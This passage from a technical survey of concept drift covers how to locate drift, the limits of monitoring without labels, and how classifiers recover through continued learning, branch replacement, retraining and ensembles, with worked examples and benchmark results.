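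Suppose a program uses 400 of a sample's 500 examples to form ten groups, leaving about ten examples to test each group. Even if all ten examples in a group are new, chance would produce a result that one-sided in one stable group in 512. If eight of the ten are new, chance would produce a result at least that one-sided in about one stable group in nine, so the program could not tell whether the group had drifted. Keeping more examples for the test would leave fewer to form the groups, which would make the groups worse.

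Their own method uses conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one and chooses the set so that it contains the right answer with a stated probability. Here the possible answers are "before" and "after". If the program can rule out one of them for an example, that example is drifting. It works as follows:

1. The program draws a random sample of the data, with repeats, and trains a model on it to predict the period. This leaves out about a third of the examples.
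2. For each left-out example, it looks at the probability that the model gives to "before". It then calculates how many of the other left-out examples that really came from before had a probability as low as this or lower. It does the same for "after" and keeps the smaller of the two shares.
3. It repeats this many times and takes the median share for each example. A small value means that the example fits one of the two periods badly.

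For instance, the model might give a message a 3% chance of coming from before the change, while only one of 99 left-out messages from that period had a probability this low. Counting the message itself, the share with a probability this low is (1 + 1) / (1 + 99) = 2%. At a 5% threshold, the program would rule out "before" and mark the message as drifting.

The gain comes from comparing each example with all left-out examples from a period instead of only the few in its own group. The calibration uses only one number per example, so it needs little data, and the program can use any model that gives probabilities, including neural networks that form no groups.

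The researchers compared this method with four others on three sets of images and repeated each experiment 500 times. They measured how often a method gave a drifting image a stronger drift score than a stable one, where 50% is chance. In two of the sets, one of clothes and one of various objects, one class occurred only before the change and another only after it. With 120 images, ten of them drifting, the new method did best on both sets when it used a neural network. With decision trees, it did rather poorly on the clothes.

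The third set contained 500 images from the tench experiment, 98 of them drifting. The new method again performed best, this time with decision trees, but with the neural network it did worse than one of the older methods. The best model therefore depends on the data, and a user who does not know which examples are drifting cannot directly check which model is best.

A pretrained network had turned each photograph into a list of features, and flat boundaries in these features could separate the left-facing fish, the right-facing fish and the other images. The features therefore contained the information needed to locate the drift, but no method could extract it from 120 images.

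### Locating a drift takes more data than detecting it

Detection can combine evidence from the whole sample, but locating the drift requires enough evidence about each part. Ba compared detecting drift with locating it in a simulation with five categories of input, such as the topics of customers' questions to a chatbot. The simulation used only counts of how often each category occurred in an old and a new sample, without labels or classifier errors. The test adds up how far each category's counts differ from those expected without drift. To locate the drift, Ba's method reports every category that contributes more than 40% of the total.

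The drift affected two of the five categories. With 500 examples in each sample, the method identified exactly those two in 61% of the runs, although the test had already detected the drift clearly. That share rose to 83% with 1,000 examples and 98% with 5,000.

These numbers deserve little weight. Ba reports that the method named 2.4 categories on average with 500 examples, but at most two categories can each contribute more than 40% of a total. Even if the figures were right, they would apply to a single feature with a few values, a much easier case than text or images.

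The general point follows from the formula for separate monitors, not only from this simulation. If a whole class drifts and its error rate rises by 20 points, a monitor of that class needs about 200 messages from the stream to detect the rise. Confirming the rise in a particular half of the class takes about 400, and in a particular tenth about 2,000, before correcting for the number of parts tested.

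## Which drifts can be detected without labels

An error monitor, whether it covers the whole stream or a single class, needs the correct label of each message. At the support desk, an agent supplies the label within minutes. In other applications, labels may arrive months later, for only some examples, or never.

### Late and missing labels

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives typical delays before the outcomes of financial decisions are known. A fraud team that approves or refuses a payment learns 30 to 180 days later whether the payment was fraudulent. A lender may wait 12 to 36 months to learn whether a customer has repaid a loan.

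If every label arrives L examples late, a monitor that relies on labels has a detection delay of L plus the number of labels it needs from the new concept. Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, using artificial streams of 100,000 examples with four sudden drifts and labels that came 10,000 examples late. On two of the seven streams, ADWIN typically raised four alarms, on average 10,032 examples after each drift, so it needed only about 32 labels from the new concept. On one of these two streams, STEPD had an average delay of only 153 examples, but it raised 34 alarms, and an alarm that comes before the first label from the new concept can't be a response to the drift.

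When labels arrive much later than the messages, the extent of a drift matters less for the timing of the alarm. In the earlier example with ten classes, the overall monitor needed 20 labels if all ten classes drifted and 2,025 if one did. If labels arrive 10,000 messages late, the alarm comes 10,020 and 12,025 messages after the drift, respectively.

Late labels have one advantage for detectors that add up errors. An adaptive classifier can recover so fast that a Page-Hinkley test never reaches its threshold, but the classifier cannot begin to recover until the new labels arrive. If labels arrive 10,000 messages late, it makes its first 10,000 predictions after the drift with the old rule, and the test later receives 10,000 results at the full error rate. This holds only if the program scores the prediction it made when the message came in, not a new one made when the label arrives.

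Late labels reduce the classifier's accuracy. On a stream of loan applications with four sudden drifts, a Hoeffding tree that restarted after each ADWIN alarm was right 81% of the time with prompt labels and 66% with late ones.

Missing labels slow detection further, especially for rare classes. Suppose the support desk checks one message in 100, chosen at random, and safety complaints make up 1% of the stream. At 1,000 messages a day, the staff check ten and find a safety complaint about once every ten days. A separate monitor for safety complaints that needs 20 of them would take about 200 days. Alencar and colleagues also removed 99% of the labels from their streams. ADWIN then typically found no drift on three of the seven streams. It found all four drifts on two others, but it raised about 270 and 350 alarms per stream, so chance could explain these detections.

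The available labels are often a biased sample. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so if its model starts wrongly rejecting one group of customers, it will get no labels that show the mistake. The support desk would have a similar problem if its staff checked only the messages in the safety queue. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 messages are safety complaints, and that the sorter puts 90 of them in the safety queue along with ten other messages. After a drift, it finds only 30 of the complaints and still adds ten other messages. Staff would see precision fall moderately, from 90% to 75%, but they would not see recall fall from 90% to 30%, because the 70 missed complaints are in queues that nobody checks.

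Checking a fixed number of cases from each group can also give a misleading error rate. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, describe a hospital that checks an algorithm's alerts for 90 men and ten women every month, because 90% of its patients are men. Seven of the men's alerts and two of the women's are wrong, an error rate of 9%. If the hospital's patients change to 90% women and the quota stays the same, the staff still measure 9%, but the true rate is about 19%.

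### The basic limit

Without labels, a monitor has only the model's inputs and outputs. It can use these to detect some drifts, but provably not a change in P(y|x) alone.

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the messages that arrive after the change, and let f be the sorter, which the company trained before it. A label-free monitor computes some statistic T from the messages and the sorter's outputs f(X₁), …, f(Xₙ). Because f is fixed, the outputs depend only on the messages, so T is a function of the messages alone:

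T = h(X₁, …, Xₙ)

If the messages are independent and P(x) has not changed, the list X₁, …, Xₙ has the same distribution as any n messages from before the change. T then has the same distribution too, and for every alarm threshold c

P′(T > c) = P(T > c)

When a drift changes the labels but not the distribution of inputs, a monitor without labels detects it only as often as it raises false alarms. A monitor that raises a false alarm in 1% of weeks will raise an alarm in 1% of the weeks after the drift. A better statistic does not help, nor do additional models trained on old labels, because the outputs of those models still depend only on the inputs. This no longer holds when new labels influence the outputs, as in a sorter that trains on labels that arrive late.

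In the worst case, two classes are equally common, have the same shape in the input space, and swap places. If A and B are the distributions of the two classes, the inputs have the distribution ½A(x) + ½B(x) before the swap and ½B(x) + ½A(x) after it, which is the same. A frozen classifier that was right 95% of the time is now wrong 95% of the time. This is multi-class global drift with an affected share of 100% and a local error rise of 90 points, about as severe as a drift can be. If class A instead made up 80% of the stream before and after the swap, the share of inputs in its old region would fall from 80% to 20%, and a monitor of the inputs would easily detect the change.

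Swapped clusters were among the easiest drifts to detect from the classifier's errors, so error monitors and input monitors can give opposite results for the same drift. An input monitor can also raise an alarm when the error rate hasn't changed, for example if refund requests move to a chat window, which changes P(x), but the sorter still recognises them.

Solozobov tested the limit of detecting drift without labels on 1.37 million consumer loans spanning 11 years. He changed only the labels, and four monitors of the model's features and scores gave identical readings before and after. This was guaranteed because none of the four uses labels. The result confirms that the software works as intended but adds no evidence about drift.

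Benchmarks often contain drifts that change only the rule for assigning labels, such as the lending rule in the loan data. Alencar and colleagues tested a label-free detector, STUDD, which trains a second model to imitate the classifier and raises an alarm when the imitation gets worse. STUDD typically detected none of the drifts on either loan stream. It typically detected two of the four on a stream made of clusters, where a new concept probably also changes the inputs.

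### What label-free monitors measure

Two-sample tests compare a sample of old inputs with a sample of new ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for one feature at a time. For every value, it calculates the fraction of each sample that lies below that value, then takes the largest difference between the two fractions. Testing features separately can miss changes in how they occur together, or changes that are small for each feature. *FMMO* (Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan, 2026) added noise to a dataset about criminal defendants. A single-feature test did not flag a slight change in the defendants' ages, although the model wrongly classified more people as high-risk.

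The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all features at once. Using a measure of similarity between any two examples, it adds the average similarity within the old sample to the average within the new sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the samples. The result is close to zero if the old and new examples have similar distributions. Recalculating it after shuffling the examples' dates shows how large it could be by chance.

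A domain classifier is a model that tries to tell old messages from new ones, like those that help to locate drifting examples. To detect drift, the program measures the model's accuracy on messages that it left out of the training. If P(x) has not changed, no model can be right more than half the time on average. If it has, the best possible accuracy on an equal mix of old and new messages is

½ + D/2

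where D is the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. When one class in ten moves to entirely new wording, D is 0.1 and the best accuracy is 55%. Telling this from 50% by a margin of three standard deviations takes about 9/D² test messages, or 900. If half of one class moves, it takes 3,600, and if all ten classes move, about nine. The affected share therefore dilutes this signal in the same way as it dilutes the overall error rate. Zafar and colleagues add that a domain classifier doesn't show which features have changed.

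Neither method takes account of the classifier that the company uses. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) criticised earlier monitors for this and proposed one that raises an alarm when the share of examples in the region where the classifier is unsure changes. Such a monitor ignores changes far from the class boundary, which are often harmless. But *Towards Computational Performance Engineering for Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection* (2023) points out that a model can be confidently wrong after a drift, or become less confident without one. Confidence is especially unreliable for new classes, as with the neural network described earlier, which was at least 90% sure of many wrong labels.

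Confidence-based performance estimation uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate its accuracy without new labels. If the classifier is calibrated, it is right about 95% of the time when it gives a probability of 95%. If it gives this probability to 800 of 1,000 messages and 60% to the other 200, it should be right about 760 + 120 = 880 times, an accuracy of 88%. If the mix changes to 500 and 500, the estimate falls to 77.5%. The method works only while the classifier stays calibrated. If two classes swap labels, the estimate does not change, even though the true accuracy falls sharply.

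The table compares the monitors on four drifts at the support desk, assuming plenty of data and a sorter that was calibrated before the drift.

| Drift | True accuracy | Test of the inputs | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally common queues swap all their labels | Falls sharply | No alarm | Unchanged |
| The web form adds a new line to every message, which the sorter ignores | Unchanged | Alarm | Unchanged |
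| Printer messages grow from 2% to 20%, and the sorter handles them badly | Falls from 94.5% to 90% | Alarm | Falls from 94.5% to 90% |
| Refund requests move to chat, and the sorter confidently sends them elsewhere | Falls | Alarm | Unchanged |

Some monitors reduce each example to a single score, and a change in P(x) can cancel out in the scores. In *Conformal Blindness*, Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) studied two correlated variables and found a direction in which even a massive shift leaves the distribution of the scores unchanged. *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* (2026) extends the idea to images. Its experiment replaced handwritten digits with a mixture of letters designed to produce the same scores, and the monitor did not detect the change. Natural drifts will rarely cancel out so exactly, but the absence of an alarm from a score monitor doesn't prove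 that the inputs are stable.

### Local changes in data with many features

Images and texts have hundreds or thousands of features, and chance variation in all of them adds to the noise. Suppose a drift moves a share s of the examples by one standard deviation along a single feature, and a test compares the average of each of k independent features in an old and a new sample of n examples each. The test adds up the squared differences. The drift contributes s² to this total. Chance contributes about 2k/n on average, with a standard deviation of 2√(2k)/n. For the drift to stand out by three standard deviations, n must be about

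n = 6√(2k) / s²

| Features | All examples move | One in ten moves | One in 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27 | 2,700 | 270,000 |
| 100 | 85 | 8,500 | 850,000 |
| 10,000 | 850 | 85,000 | 8,500,000 |

Detecting a drift that affects a tenth of the data takes a hundred times as many examples as detecting one that affects all of it, and having a hundred times as many features multiplies the number of examples needed by another ten. Testing every feature separately is better when only one has changed. With 1,000 features and the wider margin of 4.7 standard deviations, separate tests need about 4,400 examples per sample to detect a drift in a tenth of the data, compared with 27,000 for a test that sums over all the features. But separate tests do badly when a drift consists of small changes spread over many features.

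Kore and colleagues found a similar effect of sample size in chest X-rays. They drew an old and a new sample, then replaced part of the new one with images of men. With 500 images per sample, the probability of such a difference arising by chance never fell below 10%, even when they replaced half of the new sample. With 4,000 images, it fell below 5% once they had replaced 40%. Patients aged 18 to 35 had to make up only an additional 5% of the sample for the change to be detected, whereas patients over 65 had to make up an additional 30%. The researchers could not explain this difference, and the size of the group did not predict it consistently.

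In an imbalanced stream, dilution can hide a complete change in a small cluster, which is the masking effect described earlier. Zhang and colleagues reduce this effect with ICD3, a program that monitors each cluster separately and needs no labels. ICD3 divides a block of data into many small clusters and merges those that are densely connected, so that a small group keeps its own cluster. It then trains a separate model of each cluster and checks the next block's examples against their cluster's model, so a large stable cluster cannot hide drift in a small one. Zhang and colleagues report better results than existing detectors on 14 benchmark datasets.

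The method depends on the clusters matching the groups that matter. If refund requests and delivery complaints form one cluster, a change in refund requests is still diluted. The method also can't detect a label swap between clusters, even when the data are imbalanced.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

With enough data, an input test detects changes that are irrelevant or too small to matter. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) argues that such tests ignore the model's performance and can therefore be too sensitive. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was highly significant but none indicated a change of practical importance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate tests for changes in the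 data and changes in performance, the second of which needs labels.

A program can estimate harm without new labels if it makes two assumptions. Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x. After a drift, the error rate is

error = Σ P′(x) e(x)

The program can estimate P′(x) from new inputs. It can estimate e(x) from old labelled examples, provided that P(y|x) has not changed and that the new inputs fall in regions where the old data had enough labels. Real drift breaks the first assumption. A new class or a move to unfamiliar wording breaks the second, because the program has to estimate the error rate in regions where it lacks labelled examples. The printer example satisfies both assumptions, so its estimate would be correct.

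Disagreement between models offers a partial way around the second assumption. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a method meant to raise an alarm only if the inputs have changed and the model also performs worse on them. Suppose several models all fit the old labelled data well. If two of them disagree on 20% of the new messages, at least one is wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 10% or more, though the calculation does not show which. Agreement is weaker evidence that the models are accurate, since they all learned from the same old labels and would make the same mistakes after a label swap.

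A few fresh labels can reveal much of the drift that these methods miss. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes semi-supervised detectors, which need labels for only a selected part of the data, and proposes a detector meant to find real drift even when the inputs stay the same. Ten randomly chosen labels will almost certainly reveal a severe global drift, such as two classes swapping and the error rate rising from 5% to 95%. Local real drift still takes a lot of labeling, because staff must label enough messages from the affected group without knowing which group that is.

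### When input and accuracy monitors disagreed in hospitals

Kore and colleagues compared the two kinds of monitor on 239,235 chest X-rays, taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The classifier detected 14 findings, such as signs of pneumonia. One monitor tracked the classifier's performance, measured as the chance that it ranks an image with a finding above one without it, averaged over the findings. The other used no labels. It compressed each image to 512 numbers, appended the classifier's 14 outputs, and used MMD to compare 500 images from one period of about 30 days with 500 from another.

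When COVID-19 reached the hospitals in March 2020, the label-free monitor raised an alarm, with some delay, but the performance measure hardly moved. The drift was real, because a previously uncommon pattern of lung damage suddenly became frequent and patients with other diseases stayed away. But COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so a stable average did not show that the classifier could recognise it. The average was also a coarse measure. In further tests that changed the mix of hospital sites, it moved by less than 3%, while the scores for individual findings moved more. The reference labels came from a program that read the radiologists' reports, and drift could have affected that program too.

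Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, separated detection from harm more directly. They used two neural networks that turn each chest X-ray into 1,024 numbers and then calculate the outputs from those numbers with a fixed matrix. Some changes to the 1,024 numbers don't affect the outputs. The researchers made six such changes, and a monitor of the 1,024 numbers raised an alarm for all six, while a monitor of the outputs raised none.

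They then altered the images with blur, noise, rotation and seven other distortions, each at three strengths. The internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The average shift in the predicted probabilities was the best predictor of how much the classifier's probabilities had worsened, with about half the error of a simple baseline. But it was worse than the baseline at predicting how much the classifier's ranking of images had worsened. The right label-free signal therefore depends on whether the hospital cares more about the probabilities or the ranking.

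The distortions were artificial, and both networks ranked images less well than the researchers had required beforehand, but two other networks that met the requirement gave similar results. The researchers also added six small shifts to the outputs of these two networks. The internal monitor missed all six, while the output monitor caught the four largest, which did make the probabilities worse. An internal monitor can thus raise needless alarms and still miss a harmful change.

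Monitors of deployed models also detect drifts that do little harm. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model at the Israeli health organisation Clalit that predicts which chronic patients are likely to need hospital care. A monitor of its 48 inputs detected that one blood value had drifted after a laboratory changed its test kit in March 2023. The drift did little damage because the value had little influence on the predictions, but a similar drift in an important input could have changed them.

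In a larger study, alarms coincided with worse predictions for particular groups of patients. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used the records of 143,049 patients from seven Toronto hospitals to predict deaths within two weeks. Their label-free monitor compared the outputs of a model trained on the older data. It detected a change in how often doctors at one hospital ordered a blood test for heart failure, but not a switch to a more sensitive test for heart damage at two others. After the first change, the model's chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived fell by 26 percentage points among patients with diseases of the nervous system. The monitor detected no shift when it compared the whole pandemic period with earlier years, but it did detect one in April 2020 when it used 14-day windows.

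## How long recovery takes, and whether to replace or repair the model

After a drift, a classifier makes extra mistakes until it has learned the new concept. Its operators can let it keep learning, replace the part that no longer works, or train a new model from scratch. Which response is quickest depends on how much of the stream has changed and on the definition of recovery, which varies among researchers.

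### Measures of recovery

*Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci, 2022) proposes measures of how far performance falls after a drift and how long it takes to recover. Both require knowing when the drift began. The drop is the average error over the W time steps after the drift minus the average error over the W steps before it. The restoration time is the number of steps until the error in a single step is no higher than the average before the drift.

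Local drift can make recovery look better than it is on both measures. If one of ten equally common classes falls from a recall of 90% to 30% and recovers after 2,000 messages, the overall error rate initially rises by 6 points. With a W of 10,000 messages, the measured depth is only 1.2 points. The restoration time is sensitive to chance. Suppose each step is a batch of 100 messages, and a milder drift in one class raises the overall error rate from 10% to 12%. About one batch in three would then contain ten mistakes or fewer by chance, so the measured restoration time would typically be about three batches even if the classifier had learned nothing. With batches of 1,000 messages, only about 3% would have an error rate of 10% or less by chance.

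In *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift*, Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak (2021) measure recovery by sample restoration. This is the number of examples from the start of the drift until accuracy reaches a set fraction, such as 0.9, of the highest accuracy the classifier reaches after its lowest point. In the example of the class that falls to 30%, this peak is 90%, so the target is 81%. Overall accuracy never drops below 84%, so the classifier counts as recovered even at its lowest point.

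An older measure by Shaker and Hüllermeier times recovery from when performance drops below 95% of its usual level on the old concept until it passes 95% of its usual level on the new one. In this example the threshold is 85.5%, so the measure would register the drift. If the affected class made up only 1% of the stream, accuracy would fall only to 89.4%, and timing would never start.

*DriftSurf* (Tahmasbi, Tirthapura and colleagues, 2020) defines a model as recovered once all its training data come from the new concept, regardless of its accuracy. By this definition, a plain Hoeffding tree never recovers, even if all its predictions are right again, because its old counts do not expire. A model that starts from scratch after the drift counts as recovered immediately, although it can't yet classify anything.

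For local drift, it is safest to measure accuracy separately for each class. Suppose two classes drift at once, one with 10% of the messages and one with 1%, and recall falls from 90% to 30% in both. Overall accuracy drops from 90% to 83.4%. When the larger class recovers, overall accuracy rises to 89.4%, and most managers would consider the problem solved, even though the classifier still gets 70% of the smaller class's messages wrong.

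### Waiting for labels, for the alarm and for new examples

Recovery time has up to three parts. Labels from the new concept arrive after a delay of L examples. A detector may need D more examples to raise an alarm. The model then needs m labelled examples from the part of the stream that changed, and if that part has a share s, they take about m/s examples of the stream to arrive:

recovery time ≈ L + D + m/s

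With m = 200, a class with 10% of the messages takes 2,000 messages to relearn, or two days at the support desk. A class with 1% takes 20,000 messages, or 20 days. The value of 200 is an assumption, since m depends on the model and on how hard the new concept is, but it is of the same order as the 345 examples that a Hoeffding tree needed earlier to choose a test.

The formula changes with the set-up. A classifier that learns from every label needs no alarm, so D drops out. If the program starts to store examples at an early warning, the waits for the alarm and for new examples overlap. If staff label only a random 1% of messages, the last term is 100 times as large, and a class with 10% of the messages takes 200 days to relearn.

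Detection and relearning depend on s in different ways. The table compares them for one class whose error rate rises from 10% to 70%. Detection uses the simple three-standard-deviation test on the overall error rate.

| Class's share of the stream | Messages until the alarm | Messages to relearn the class |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 225 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 22,500 | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,250,000 | 200,000 |

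For common classes, relearning takes most of the recovery time, so a better detector would help little. For classes with less than about 1% of the messages, detection takes longer than relearning. This threshold depends on the severity of the drift. If the error rate rises by only 20 percentage points, detection and relearning take equally long for a class with 10% of the messages.

Recovery need not take longer when several classes drift than when one does. Examples of all the drifting classes arrive over the same period, so recovery ends when the class with the largest m/s has recovered. The number of affected classes therefore changes how far performance drops more than how long the drop lasts.

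The affected class's share of all messages also has little effect on the total number of extra mistakes. If the error rate on affected messages stays d percentage points higher until the model has seen m of them, the drift causes about m × d extra mistakes. With m = 200 and a rise of 60 points, that is 120 misrouted messages, whether the 200 arrive over two days or 20.

### Keep learning, replace a branch or start again

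A plain Hoeffding tree responds to drift only by continuing to learn. It needs no alarm, and each new label changes only one leaf, so the rules for other messages stay intact. But old counts can delay recovery, as in the leaf full of cancellation requests labelled "billing".

An adaptive Hoeffding tree has an ADWIN detector at every node that monitors errors only on the examples passing through that node. When a detector raises an alarm, the program starts growing a replacement for the branch below it. The old branch keeps making predictions until the replacement is more accurate. The new branch starts without the old counts, and the rest of the tree stays as it was.

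When the program starts again after an alarm, it discards the whole tree. This removes the outdated counts but also the correct ones, so the program has to relearn every class, and the rarest class determines how long recovery takes. If a class with 10% of the messages drifts and the rarest class has 1%, replacing a branch takes about 2,000 messages and starting again takes about 20,000.

The next table compares the extra mistakes in a simple case. Ten classes are equally common, and recall in a drifting class falls from 90% to 30%. The plain tree has 1,000 old examples of each class in its leaves and needs 1,000 new ones to change its predictions. A new branch or tree needs 200 examples of a class to learn it, and a new tree has a recall of 10% until then. The figures exclude mistakes made before the alarm.

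| Response | One class drifts | All ten classes drift |
|---|---|---|
| Keep learning | 600 mistakes in 10,000 messages | 6,000 mistakes in 10,000 messages |
| Replace the affected branches | 120 in 2,000 | 1,200 in 2,000 |
| Start again | 1,600 in 2,000 | 1,600 in 2,000 |

Starting again with a new tree causes the same number of mistakes whatever has drifted. That is thirteen times as many as replacing a branch when one class drifts, but only a third more when all ten do. Starting again would cause the fewest mistakes of any response only if the old rules had become worse than guessing. If a leaf held more than about 2,700 old examples, a new tree would make fewer mistakes than waiting for a plain tree to adapt, even if only one class had drifted.

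The case assumes that each class has its own branches, which is often untrue. A class may be scattered across many branches, and a branch usually contains several classes, so replacing a branch also erases correct rules. The messages from Portugal are a difficult case because they are spread across all ten queues. Unless the tree happens to split on country or language, every branch contains a few of them and no branch looks clearly broken.

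### How the three responses did in the benchmark

Aguiar and Cano tested all three responses on their artificial streams. Comparing methods within one experiment matters because published results differ widely between papers. Haug and colleagues found that five papers reported accuracies between 66.8% and 80.3% for a Hoeffding tree on the same forest data.

Aguiar and Cano replace the model by starting to train a new tree when ADWIN gives a warning and switching to it completely when ADWIN raises an alarm. The table gives the average accuracy over the whole stream.

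| Drift | Plain tree | Branch replacement | Start again after alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-class local | 66.9% | 70.7% | 50.1% |
| Multi-class local | 60.8% | 65.2% | 44.9% |
| Single-class global | 68.2% | 71.6% | 52.6% |
| Multi-class global | 58.8% | 63.3% | 45.5% |

Branch replacement improved accuracy by 3.4 to 4.5 points over the plain tree. Starting again lost 16.8 points after single-class local drift, about a quarter of the plain tree's accuracy, and 13.3 points after multi-class global drift, a slightly smaller share. Starting again therefore did more harm after local drift, as expected, but this difference was small compared with the loss it caused in every category.

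Frequent false alarms explain part of that loss. For single-class local drift, ADWIN raised about four alarms per stream when it monitored the plain tree, and nearly all of them were false. A loss of 16.8 points over 100,000 examples is about 16,800 extra mistakes, so each of four new trees would have to add about 4,200. That seems possible only if a tree had not finished regrowing before the next alarm. There may also have been more alarms than with the plain tree, because a new tree's error rate falls quickly and ADWIN also reacts to improvements. Aguiar and Cano mention such alarms as a weakness of detectors that monitor only errors.

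In the example curves, starting again beat the plain tree only after multi-class global drift, and the plain tree was ahead again by the end of the stream. The curves show individual streams, so they are weaker evidence than the averages.

The averages do not measure recovery time, because they include the period before the drift and long stretches after it. Part of the gain from branch replacement may have little to do with the drift, because the adaptive tree may also have replaced branches that were poor from the start. In a ten-class stream, a change in less than half of one class affects under 5% of the examples, so faster recovery could add nearly four points only if the plain tree got almost all of those examples wrong for most of the stream.

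Webb and colleagues suggested keeping and refining a model after a minor drift and considering a new one after a major drift. The benchmark results support the first suggestion. The only support for the second is a temporary advantage for a new model in the example curves, and on average, keeping the old model worked better even after a major drift.

### Testing a new model before switching

Aguiar and Cano's results do not show how much of the damage came from false alarms and how much from discarding a model that was still mostly right. Tahmasbi and colleagues separated the two to some extent by including an ideal method called Aware, which knows when every drift occurs and starts a new model at that moment, so it never reacts to a false alarm. Their own method, DriftSurf, still made fewer errors than Aware on seven of 13 test streams. On a version of SEA without noise, Aware misclassified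 13.7% of examples and DriftSurf 8.8%. This is probably because much of the old data remained valid after each drift, so starting again discarded useful information even with perfect timing.

DriftSurf treats an alarm as a reason to test a new model. It works on batches of examples:

1. In its normal state, the program measures the current model's average loss on each new batch before training on it. If the loss exceeds the model's best result so far by more than a set margin, the program enters a test phase.
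2. It starts a second model from scratch and trains both models on the next r batches. For each batch, it makes predictions with whichever model did better on the previous one.
3. After r batches, it compares the two models over the whole test phase and keeps the better one.

A false alarm therefore requires some extra computation, but the program usually keeps the old model. If a drift begins during a test phase, both models train on a mixture of concepts. To detect this, the program starts another model when it returns to its normal state. If the current model does worse than this newer one by half the usual margin, the program begins another test phase.

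Tahmasbi and colleagues prove a bound on the recovery time after a sudden drift, under technical assumptions about the loss. Let p be the probability that a batch after the drift starts a test phase, and let p* be the probability that the new model wins the test. With a probability of at least 1 − ε₁ − ε₂, recovery takes at most

kr + (2/p) × (ln(1/ε₁) + k ln 2)

batches, where k is the number of test phases that the program needs and satisfies

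k < 1/p* + √( ((1 − ε₂)/ε₂) × (1 − p*)/p*² )

If r is 4 and ε₁ and ε₂ are both 0.025, the bound is about 27 batches when p and p* are both 0.9, and about 1,300 when they are both 0.1.

Local drift makes both probabilities small. A drift in one of ten classes may raise the loss by less than the margin, in which case test phases start only by chance. Even if one starts, the new model has only a few batches to outperform an old model that is still right on 84% of all messages. It will usually fail, and keeping the old model is then the better choice. The old model keeps training on old and new examples together, and its accuracy may well return. But by the researchers' definition it has not recovered, because it still uses data from the old concept. The bound is therefore informative about severe global drift but gives almost no information about local drift.

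In experiments that all used logistic regression, DriftSurf made fewer errors than MDDM on seven of the 13 streams, tied on three and did worse on three. MDDM discards its model after each alarm, and the gap was large where false alarms were common. On the forest data, MDDM signalled drift continually and misclassified 31.3% of examples, compared with 26.8% for DriftSurf. On the SEA stream with 20% noise, MDDM misclassified 29.3% and DriftSurf 24.6%.

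A learner that trained on all past data and never reacted to drift did best on a dataset of electricity prices. Tahmasbi and colleagues also found real drifts after which a model with many parameters could fit the old and new concepts at once. In those cases, continuing to train the model was more efficient than starting again.

### Ensembles

An ensemble can respond in the same ways as a single tree, but in smaller steps. The options Kozal and colleagues list include changing the members' votes, training the members on new examples, and replacing outdated members. Replacing one of ten members leaves nine that still recognise the unaffected classes.

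The old members can also delay recovery. Suppose ten members vote, and the program replaces one of them after every block of 2,000 messages, which contains 200 examples of each class. If all votes count equally, correcting the predictions for a drifted class takes six new members, or 12,000 messages. Many ensembles give accurate members more weight. After a drift in all ten classes, the old members' accuracy is 30% and the new members' 90%, so if weights are proportional to accuracy, three new members can outvote seven old ones. After a drift in one class, the old members are still 84% accurate overall, and it takes five new members to outvote them. Because the weights depend on overall accuracy, a local drift hardly reduces the old members' influence.

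Tahmasbi and colleagues observed a delay of this kind with AUE, an ensemble of ten models that weights members by their recent accuracy. It adapted more slowly than DriftSurf to sudden changes in the forest data because the old members still had some influence. AUE also used five times as much computation. Even so, it made slightly fewer errors than DriftSurf on a few streams, including the electricity prices.

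The adaptive random forest can recover without waiting for new trees, because all its trees keep learning. In the experiments by Minato and colleagues, updates to existing leaves accounted for nearly all of its recovery.

Ensembles that learn in blocks recover more slowly when the blocks are larger. Kozal and colleagues found that an ensemble needed roughly the same number of updates to recover whatever the block size, so larger blocks meant more examples. Their method reduces the block size to 30 examples after an alarm, then increases it by up to 10% at each step. Returning to a normal size of 1,000 would take about 40 updates, unless the program detects earlier that accuracy has stabilised. After sudden drifts, the method roughly halved the number of examples needed for recovery in the best cases. It brought no large benefit after gradual and incremental drifts, where stabilisation was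 hard to detect.

Small blocks work better for common classes than for rare ones. Kozal and colleagues tested their method on artificial two-class streams and on real streams, and in the insect recordings they balanced each block by repeating examples. At the support desk, a block of 30 messages contains on average three messages from a class that makes up 10% of the stream. For a class that makes up 1%, about three blocks in four contain no messages, and a member trained on such a block cannot recognise the class.

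### Retraining after an alarm in one cluster

Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues (2026), in *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation*, compared several rules for when to retrain. They used three classification datasets (income, wine quality and breast cancer) and two datasets with numerical targets. They divided each dataset into five clusters and built a stream that passes through one cluster after another.

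The first rule retrains the model after every batch on a sliding window of the latest 1,500 examples. The second uses a single ADWIN detector for all errors and retrains on the current batch after an alarm. The third uses a separate ADWIN detector for each cluster and retrains the whole model on the current and previous batches if any detector raises an alarm. The table gives average accuracy on the classification datasets and, after the slash, the average number of examples used for updates.

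| Classifier | Never updated | Sliding window | One detector | Detector per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
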